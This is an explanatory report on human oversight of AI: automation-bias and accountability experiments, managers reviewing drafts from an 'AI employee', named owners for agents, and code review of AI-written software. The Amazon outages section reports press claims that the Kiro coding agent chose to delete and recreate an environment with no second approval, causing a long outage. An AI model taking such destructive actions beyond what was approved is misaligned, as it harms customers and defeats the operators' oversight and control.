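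| Participants who used the assistant | None available | 82% | 63% | 91% |
| Mental effort of preparing (1–7) | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Sense that the work was their own (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

AI raised coverage by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the two versions with a sheet did 2.4 percentage points better than the plain chatbot. The difference between the two sheets could be due to chance. These gains are modest, since even the best group missed two-thirds of the points to be covered. More than half of the people who entered the study are missing from the results, and the share who finished differed between interfaces. If struggling participants were more likely to quit when they had a sheet, the sheets would look better than they are.

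The interfaces had a larger effect on what people asked. Most Chatbot users wanted help with reading, such as summaries. Co-Evolving users more often asked for analysis, for example why the commander might resist independently vetted workers. The researchers counted four kinds of analytic request. Co-Evolving users made 2.4 of these kinds on average, compared with 1.2 for Chatbot users and 1.0 for AI-Prefilled users.

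Participants rarely asked the AI to check or defend a claim (72 of 2,992 messages), although some may have checked claims themselves in the documents. Ma and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's work, so their results show how much participants used it but not how often they accepted bad advice.

The sheet had no section on what might go wrong with a proposed deal, and none of the AI versions detectably improved participants' answers to that question. The designer of such a sheet therefore influences which risks users overlook.

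### Why AI did not make the work feel easier

Taken together, the AI groups reported about as much effort as the Reader group, probably partly because of the task itself. Reading all the documents in 15 minutes would require 465 words a minute, faster than most people can read. Everyone had the same time limit, so AI could change how participants spent the 15 minutes but not how long they worked. The ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences.

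AI also creates work, because users have to decide what to ask, read the answer and fit it into what they already know. Participants with the prefilled sheet had a long analysis to read from the start, in addition to the documents, while those with the Co-Evolving sheet received similar material in small pieces when they asked for it. Ma and colleagues hypothesize that this control over the pace made Co-Evolving feel less demanding than AI-Prefilled. The gap between those two versions is statistically clear. The smaller gap between AI-Prefilled and Reader could easily be chance, so the study does not establish that working from a finished draft is harder than working without AI.

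An older experiment found that automation can make people less watchful without making the work feel easier. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that announced events but missed six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, yet both groups found the task equally difficult. The aid still raised overall correct responses from 84 out of 100 to 89. An employer therefore can't tell whether people are checking an AI system by asking how hard they are working.

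In the negotiation study, participants felt equally in control of the process with all four interfaces, but participants who had AI help felt less ownership of the result. The ownership score included whether they felt responsible for the content. This is a problem for employers who expect an employee to answer for AI-assisted work because she directed it, since she may agree that she was in charge but still feel that the work is not quite hers.

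### Making people think before they accept advice

The best-known experiment on this question, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates today's chatbots. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a statement of the AI's confidence when that confidence was low.

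Others used a "cognitive forcing function", a design meant to make people think before they accept advice. In the three versions tested, participants had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the AI's suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines the three and shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
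|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48%, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice.

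On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 2.6 points (0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 5). This calculation is rough, because the overall difference was not statistically significant and people might treat a better AI differently. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a very accurate AI if accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

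Explanations protect against AI errors less than people might expect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Teams were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that an explanation can help when it makes an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. A link to the sentence that supports a claim makes checking easier in this way, unlike a fluent paragraph about why the claim is plausible.

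Showing the AI's confidence has not worked much better. In the meal experiment, adding it to the explanation did not significantly change overall performance. The radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays did not become more accurate on average.

More recent work has tested questions as an alternative to delays. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Using both prompts brought no clear benefit and may have been worse than using one. Participants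 considered the "what if" question more helpful, though, so a company choosing between the prompts by user ratings would probably pick the less effective one.

Friction has other drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues note that users often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 items also adds more than eight hours, and some decisions would otherwise take less than 30 seconds.

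### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua changed the quality of the AI but not the interface. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew their scores. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AI systems, which were prediction algorithms, not chatbots. He told those with AI how accurate their system was.

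The figures for recruiters below are approximate. They come from adding each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| AI assistance | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect AI | Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, and followed the AI's advice more often. But they spent about as long as recruiters without any AI, so the experiment does not show that good AI made them lazier than they would have been without it. Recruiters opened about as many sections of each application with either AI. Those with the weaker AI may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe it.

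The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, the weaker AI's users did better, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The estimates slightly favor recruiters with good AI over those with no AI, although Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), says that those with good AI decided worse.

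Dell’Acqua's mathematical model helps explain how effort can fall without much change in accuracy. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and for a cost C she can check an application and be certain of deciding correctly. If the AI's signal leaves her with a probability P that the applicant is good enough, she checks only when

C < P < 1 − C

A more accurate AI produces more probabilities close to 0 or 1, so she checks less. Suppose half the applicants are good enough and C is 0.2. The model then gives these results:

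| AI's own accuracy | Applications she checks | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% |

Replacing an AI that is 75% accurate with one that is 85% accurate nearly halves the checking and barely changes the accuracy of the final decisions. The better AI lowers that accuracy slightly, from 99.0% to 98.4%, if checking has a cost of only 0.1, but raises it from 91.0% to 92.9% if the cost is 0.3. The model overstates the value of people because it assumes that a check always finds the truth, while real recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

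That low figure is the basis of Collins's main objection. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, while recruiters who could overrule it were right 74%. He concludes that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks instead of trying to keep them attentive. He is right about this task, and deliberately supplying a weaker AI would be a strange remedy. His conclusion extends less easily to ordinary hiring, where a recruiter may know things about the job that the AI does not, and where there is no test score to settle who was right.

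Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions said the better AI had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", and this wording may have affected how closely recruiters looked.

### Making people answer for their accuracy

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias by requiring participants in a computerised flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less bias, but other kinds of accountability did not help. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that accountable participants missed fewer problems the automation had failed to flag and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

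It makes sense that the kind of accountability matters, since people have a reason to check the machine's answer if they must justify their accuracy, and to accept it if they must justify their speed. Waymo's remote agents have both reasons, because the company measures their correctness and handling time.

Other early studies gave mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to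 more errors, except among students who were accountable for their decisions.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2000 experiment with a modern AI model. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier studies of accountability in work with automation and added one with 40 participants. That study was later published in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021). Participants played a simulation alongside a computer agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the agent. The prospect of having to explain themselves may not have caused the difference, because people who think nobody is recording their work may stop trying. The study also did not measure whether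 people caught an AI's mistakes.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied a task closer to office work, in which an AI system recommended job applicants. Participants checked more when warned that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more chose more suitable applicants. This supports Collins's suspicion that a few words about an AI's mistakes can change how people use it. The finding is compatible with the 2000 result, because being reminded of responsibility is different from having to justify a decision to someone. But it suggests that employers should not expect much from an on-screen reminder that the user is responsible.

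Automation bias has persisted. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which an advanced language model swayed doctors even when it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A new test of accountability would need to count rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice. It would also need to specify what people must justify, because accountability can give people a reason to agree with the AI, as when a radiologist expects a jury to punish her for overruling a correct one.

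## Managers who review the work of an AI employee

Some companies now present AI systems to their staff as colleagues, with names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents (programs that can take actions as well as produce text) on an organisation or workflow chart. The researchers then tested in an experiment whether managers check a document differently when they believe an AI employee wrote it.

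"Heath Ledger" is an invented example of an AI employee that processes invoices in a finance department. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, writes a memo about any discrepancies and recommends whether to pay. It can request missing paperwork by itself, but a human manager has to approve each payment. A manager who approves the memos without checking them keeps formal authority but gives the real authority to the software.

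One manager told the researchers that nobody would give the AI a bad performance review for a mistake. But the manager also said that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". On that view, nobody who could face consequences is accountable for the mistake.

### Three descriptions of the same drafts

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

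Managers in the same field all reviewed the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the stated source. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

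The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines the share of planted errors that the manager found (R) with the share of her flags that marked real errors (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A manager who flags everything finds every error, but only a low share of her flags are correct, so she does not get a high score. On average, managers in the AI tool group found 41% of the errors, and 70% of their flags were correct.

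After the review, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leaders and others. They also decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Almost everyone asked when doing so carried no penalty, so the researchers offered a second choice. This time, managers who asked for help gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more.

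In the full sample, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. The results were different for managers whose organisations already had AI agents on an organisation chart. In each cell below, the first figure is the average for the AI tool group, and the second is the difference in points for the AI employee group.

| | All managers | AI not on their chart | AI on their chart |
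|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection (F1, out of 100) | 48, −0.4 | 49, +1.5 | 44, −6.9 |
| Asked for another reviewer, with stakes (%) | 46, +2.6 | 45, −3.1 | 50, +22.1 |
| Accountability given to themselves | 59, −1.7 | 62, +0.5 | 51, −9.3 |
| Accountability given to the AI | 14, +3.2 | 12, +1.7 | 19, +8.4 |

Among managers whose organization chart included AI, the error detection score fell by 16% and requests for another reviewer rose by 44%. These managers found about 30% of the planted errors in the AI employee's drafts, compared with 37% in the AI tool's drafts. The same pattern did not appear with the human employee's drafts, so the word "employee" alone does not explain it.

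### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The subgroup of managers with AI on their organisation chart is small. If it made up 23% of the managers in the experiment, as in the survey, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each description. The effect of the AI employee label on error detection differed by 8.4 points between organisations with and without AI on their chart, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 16. The differences in accountability are significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

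Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a subgroup with a striking result. Wiles and colleagues pre-registered their outcomes but do not report pre-registering this division. In their favour, they asked about organisation charts before the experiment and had a reason to expect a difference, since a manager who has never seen an AI employee may not take the label seriously. They also did not find the pattern when they divided the managers by daily AI use, company size or whether they worked in technology.

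Those checks cannot rule out every other difference, because the researchers did not choose which companies put AI on their charts. For instance, managers in the subgroup were less senior on average. They were also more likely to say they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly (66%, against 59% of other managers), although they scored slightly lower on the AI tool's drafts. A more convincing study would randomly assign departments within one company to list an AI agent on their chart or leave it off.

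The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had used the AI themselves and had only recently started, whereas ALEX-3 was described as a subordinate of six months that had drafted the documents. A manager may check her own draft more carefully than someone else's, whatever she calls the software. If so, renaming ALEX-3 a tool would not make her check more carefully while it still drafted documents without her.

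The extra requests for review are also not clearly a failure of oversight. Under the experiment's rules, asking for help was the better choice for anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors, and the average manager in the subgroup had caught far fewer. Those who reviewed the AI employee's drafts made the better choice about 17 percentage points more often than those who reviewed the tool's, perhaps because they realised they had done a poor job. In a real company, however, a second review takes up a colleague's time, and the colleague may assume the manager has already looked carefully.

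Press summaries dropped most of these qualifications. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* presents the 44% rise in requests for review as applying to managers in general. In the full sample, the rise was about 6% and could easily be due to chance. The article also describes managers as passing the work on instead of checking it, but in the experiment they decided whether to request a second reviewer only after their own review time had ended. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) introduces the research by saying that managers in general scrutinise AI "employees" less than AI tools. The experiment found no sign of this at organisations without AI on their organisation charts, where most of the surveyed managers worked.

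Fortune (2026) reports that participants with an AI employee were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them, but in the March 2026 version of the paper, labeling the AI an employee had no significant effect on worries about job security. Survey respondents did worry more about job security where leaders described AI as a teammate or employee, but this is a correlation, and such companies may also automate more jobs.

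### More blame for a person who works with AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite result. In four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total, they described a bank loan team made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the description didn't show which member had caused it. Participants then rated a human member's responsibility on a 100-point scale, with some imagining they were that person and others judging someone else.

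| Mistake | Person judged | Paired with a human | Paired with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsification or irresponsible lending | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 | 14.2 |
| Filing error | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| Irresponsible lending | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
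| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

In every comparison, people were held more responsible when they worked with AI than when they worked with another human. In the fourth experiment, participants rated themselves 8 to 10 points less responsible than they rated others, but working with AI raised both ratings by a similar amount. Participants who shared the work with AI therefore held themselves about as responsible as they would have held someone else who shared it with a human.

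Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy, or how free people think someone is to choose what to do. When it is unclear who caused a mistake, people ask who could have acted differently. They see an AI system as constrained by its instructions, training and limited role in the team, but see its human colleague as free to question or overrule its work, so they hold her more responsible. People similarly blame an employee less for harm she caused under narrow orders than for harm caused on her own initiative.

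In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for the effect. Other experiments found no support for two rival explanations, that AI threatens people's self-worth and that people think AI lacks a mind. This complicates Avery's suggestion that people assign more fault to whoever seems more capable of moral judgement. However, no experiment varied only the AI's autonomy, so the effect is better established than its explanation. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, and every scenario was about bank lending.

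The participants' reasoning is partly sensible, since a person who can overrule the AI has more control than one who can't. But nothing in the scenarios showed that the loan officer had noticed the problem or had time to check. By the same reasoning, the bank's managers and the AI's designers also deserve some of the blame, because they set the limits that made the AI seem unable to act freely. If an investigation stops at the loan officer, she may become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

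### Whether the two findings conflict

Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. A manager can, without contradiction, hold an AI employee more accountable than a tool but less accountable than a person.

The experiment with managers allows a more direct comparison, because one group reviewed a human employee's drafts. That group kept about 56 of the 100 points for themselves and gave about 35 to their team. When the employee was an AI, managers at organisations without AI on the chart kept 3.8 points more for themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, though the estimate here is uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 9.2). Managers at organisations with AI on the chart kept about 6 points less when the employee was an AI.

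Perceived autonomy could explain that reversal too. An AI agent with a job description and a place on the org chart may seem freer to make decisions, so managers blame it more and themselves less. If this is right, companies that give agents more independence will make it easier for supervisors to feel that mistakes are not theirs. Nobody has tested this by varying an agent's formal role and its actual freedom separately.

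The situations also differed in ways that could affect blame. The managers were reviewing a subordinate's drafts, and no harm had occurred. In the bank scenarios, the person and the AI were teammates and the harm had already happened. A manager might assign a good deal of accountability to ALEX-3 while reviewing a budget, then find after a costly mistake that others hold her responsible. Both findings could therefore be true of the same manager, who would take more of the blame for mistakes in work she had checked less.

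Surveys that ask who should take the blame have produced a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board (Gaetano, *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, 2026). The answer probably depends partly on how much the company lets its AI do. Researchers at the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies for the *2026 AI Adoption Report*, published in October by Knowledge at Wharton. According to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), 67% use agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let them act autonomously. At most of the companies that use agents, a person presumably still approves some of the work and is easy to blame.

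### Teammate or tool

Supporters of calling AI agents "teammates" argue that companies manage colleagues better than they manage software. Asana, which sells software for organising work, makes this case in a report described by Startups Magazine. The report recommends giving agents the right context, defining their responsibilities, providing feedback and measuring their accuracy. Mark Hoffman of Asana says that employees hesitate to delegate important tasks when nobody is responsible for mistakes. Unlike a spreadsheet, Heath Ledger can contact suppliers and schedule payments, so the company should write down what it may do and review its work.

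A report by Wharton and the consulting firm Accenture makes a related case for managing people and agents as one workforce. Co-author James Crowley of Accenture told Fortune (2026) that he wants "humans in the lead, not in the loop". On this view, a person should direct the agents' work from the start rather than only approve the results at the end.

Matthew Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, makes the best argument for the other side. He told Fortune that AI is "just a piece of software" that nobody can hire or fire, so a person has to be responsible for the process. Treating AI as an employee encourages people to shift that responsibility in their minds to something that cannot bear it. According to PYMNTS, a participant in the research described colleagues who routinely said "Kevin made a mistake" about an AI system called Kevin. That leaves out who set Kevin up and who was supposed to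 check the result.

The experiment also found little evidence that a human label makes AI more welcome. The label did not significantly change managers' interest in adopting AI, although about 90% were already interested, which left little room for an increase. It did make them about 11 percentage points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee. But managers still did not treat ALEX-3 like a person. They were 23 points more willing to give decision-making power to the human Alex than to an AI tool, and only about 6 points more willing to give it to ALEX-3 than to the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

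Companies can follow most of Asana's recommendations, such as defining an agent's permissions, recording its errors and training the people who use it, without calling the agent a "teammate". Since that word has no demonstrated benefit for work quality and may weaken checking at some companies, "tool" is the safer word. But critics of "teammate" should not expect too much from the change, because companies will still have to decide who checks work that an agent started and finished on its own.

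### A named owner for every agent

Wiles and colleagues propose that companies pair each agent with a human owner who is explicitly accountable for it. They also recommend minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and rules that stop managers from substituting a second review for their own. PYMNTS quotes Wiles as saying that if an agent does something wrong, the person who owns it will be held responsible.

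Without a named owner, five departments that use Heath Ledger can each assume that another is watching its error rate. An owner receives the complaints from all five and can notice when they have the same cause. She also has a reason to object before the company expands the agent's powers. Outsiders benefit too if they can find out whom to contact, which is often difficult now. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites data from Arkose Labs, a security company, on AI agents that visit its customers' websites. In 97.7% of the visits that the company considered legitimate, the agent carried no verified information about what it was or whom it represented.

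Naming an owner may not make her more careful. Managers in the AI employee group had already read that ALEX-3 reported directly to them, so each was in effect its named supervisor. At organisations with AI on the organisation chart, they still checked less well and took less of the accountability. Kupfer and colleagues likewise found that telling people they were responsible for a decision did not make them check more. Nobody appears to have tested whether naming an owner reduces errors. The Wharton survey found that companies with a chief AI officer more often reported strong returns than those that gave the job to an existing executive (58% against 24%). But companies that already do well with AI may be more likely to create the post, and financial returns don't measure how well a company catches mistakes.

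The more serious objection is that a company could use the owner as a scapegoat. If she cannot see what the agent did, change how it works or stop it, naming her as owner lets the company punish her for a failure but does nothing to prevent it. To oversee the agent Heath Ledger, she would need a record of which documents it read before recommending each payment. She would also need the power to lower the amount it can schedule without approval, and to suspend it without being penalized if suppliers then complain about late payment. Without that protection, her right to suspend the agent could weaken under pressure, as the right to stop the line did at NUMMI.

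Many companies probably cannot yet give an owner the information she needs to show whether her agent caused an incident. In a February 2026 survey by Arkose Labs that Stojan reports, only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused one. Arkose sells security products and benefits from such worries, so its figure may overstate the problem. Executives may also believe that an owner has enough training for the job when she does not. In the Wharton survey, 78% of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry-level and mid-level employees agreed.

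Even an owner with good records cannot check everything. Suppose Heath Ledger handles 400 invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong. At two minutes each, checking all of them would take more than 13 hours, so the owner spends an hour on a random sample of 30. Suppose also that she recognises 41% of the errors she looks at, the rate at which managers found errors in the AI tool's drafts. Her chance of spotting at least one error is

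1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.41)³⁰ ≈ 12% on a given day,

A manager's chance of seeing a recurring error at least once is 46% over a five-day week and more than 90% over four weeks. It would be unfair to punish her for a single wrong payment, which she would probably never have seen, but reasonable to ask her why the same kind of error had continued for three months.

An owner's powers also depend on where the agent came from. If the company bought Heath Ledger from a vendor, she may control its instructions and permissions but not the underlying model, which the vendor can update overnight. She can answer for keeping it in use after the errors became apparent, but the vendor should answer for a faulty update that she could not have detected. Some failures also arise between agents, such as when one changes the format of a purchase order and another misreads it. Both owners may have done their jobs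 properly, so someone above them has to be accountable for how the agents work together.

Companies still need owners, but these limits are reasons to choose them carefully. Before naming a junior manager as owner, a company should find out whether she can suspend the agent on her own authority. If she needs her director's permission, the director is the better choice.

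## Software written by AI agents: review, outages and sign-off

The owner of an invoice agent can check only a sample of its work. Software companies, by contrast, have usually aimed to have a second person read every change before customers use it. AI agents now write code faster than people can read it, so companies have to decide which changes still need a human reader and what that person's approval means.

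### From request to running system

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers pay in instalments. A programmer, or an AI agent working for her, writes the change in a separate copy of the program. She then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the change. Automated tests check that older features still work, and a colleague reads the new code. If the tests pass and the colleague approves, someone merges the change into the main version. The company then deploys that version, which means installing it on the computers that serve customers.

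If a team's programmers open eight pull requests a day and its reviewers can handle ten, everything gets through. If AI then doubles the programmers' output to 16, the team delivers ten a day, only 25% more than before, and the other six join a backlog. After 20 working days, 120 pull requests are waiting, and a new one will take 12 working days to get through.

Delays grow long even before the reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where pull requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from opening to approval is

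1 / (C − A) days

where C is the number of pull requests the reviewers can handle in a day and A is the number that arrive.

| Pull requests opened per day | Delivered per day | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.6 | 9.6 | 2.5 days |
| 16 | 10 | Keeps growing |

A 20% increase in pull requests, from 8 to 9.6 a day, makes the wait for review five times as long. Longer pull requests make this worse. If AI doubles their number and each also takes twice as long to read, the reviewers can handle only five a day, and the team delivers less than it did without AI. Like the faster robot on an assembly line, the agent speeds up a step that was not the slowest. The easiest way to clear the backlog is to read less carefully, which reduces delays but causes outages.

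### Surveys and usage data

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software developers every year about throughput, the speed at which teams deliver changes, and about the stability of what they release. According to andygauge's summary, the 2024 survey linked each 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in the 2025 survey AI improved throughput but often reduced stability. TechTarget's *Google DORA* likewise describes the delivery bottleneck as resolved and the stability problem as unresolved. Google (2025) adds that in organisations with poor internal systems, "downstream chaos" often cancels out the time that AI saves individual developers. These are correlations in survey answers, so they cannot establish that AI caused the instability.

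In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experiments from that period are now dated because they tested assistants far weaker than today's agents. Much of the newer evidence comes from companies' records of their own or their customers' work, which cover current tools but lack random assignment.

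Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes 2026 data on 22,000 developers. Epics (large pieces of planned work) completed per developer rose 66.2%, while median review time for pull requests rose 441%, compared with 91% in the company's 2025 data. In the queue model, about 20% more pull requests would be enough to increase review time this much. The rise in epics suggests that review delays work without cancelling the gains from AI. But Faros sells software for measuring developers' work, and it also found that quality and stability had worsened considerably.

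*AI in engineering*, by DX, another company that measures developers' work, reports that by the second quarter of 2026 AI wrote more than half of the code teams merged. It also mentions concerns about pull request size and failure rates. A rule requiring extra review for AI-written code would therefore now apply to much of a typical company's code.

### Amazon's outages

In 2026 the press linked two sets of outages at Amazon to AI coding tools. The first involved Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), where an interruption in one of its 39 regions in December 2025 affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon confirmed the interruption and blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon called this a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour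 AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The Financial Times, relying on anonymous employees, gave a more alarming account and put the outage at 13 hours. One of its sources, quoted by TechTarget, said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reports that such changes normally needed a second person's approval but that the engineers involved had not needed it. A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

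The second set hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, Fortune (2026) reports. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

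| | Amazon's account | Press accounts from employees or internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| December outage | Brief, one service in one region | 13 hours |
| Its cause | An engineer's permissions were too broad | Kiro had an engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve its changes |
| Other AWS outages involving AI | None | At least one |
| March outages | One involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code | AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend |
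| New approval rules | Peer review for access to live AWS systems, no new rule for engineers using AI | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes |

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible, because an agent with too many permissions can do damage that it could not do with fewer. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. But a person who gives an agent a task may not know that it is about to delete something, as she would if she typed the command herself. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but it is unclear whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion.

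"User error" is also a narrow description of a fault in access controls, since a tool's user does not necessarily set her own permissions. Docker, a software company, describes an internal Amazon memo that set a target for 80% of the company's engineers to use Kiro every week by the end of 2025, and says that rules on peer review had not kept up. If this second-hand account is accurate, managers were measuring whether engineers used the tool before they had settled who should check its work. Amazon's remedy was better than the label "user error" because making peer review mandatory for access to live systems changed the conditions that had let one person's mistake through.

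In the March case, Amazon stated that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because an engineer had acted on wrong advice that an AI tool took from an old wiki. He might have made the same mistake if he had read the wiki himself, but he would have had a chance to notice how old it was. Amazon conceded that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Stricter review of AI-written code would not have helped, because no AI had written the code.

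The most disputed part of the story is whether Amazon now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Tom's Hardware repeats the claim that it does, but Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocked the company for publishing two corrections to press reports in three weeks.

Such a rule could easily move the bottleneck to approvals. If a senior engineer supervises five people who each make four AI-assisted changes a day, and she spends 20 minutes reviewing each change, approvals will take her six hours and 40 minutes a day. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, reportedly proposed a more practical approach, "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. This would direct reviewers' time to the changes that could do the most harm,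 whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Two large rewrites

Other companies have changed enormous amounts of code with few people and little apparent trouble. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, in the programming language Zig. Its users kept running into crashes and memory leaks, many of which Rust prevents automatically. In May 2026 Sumner had AI agents translate the whole program into Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

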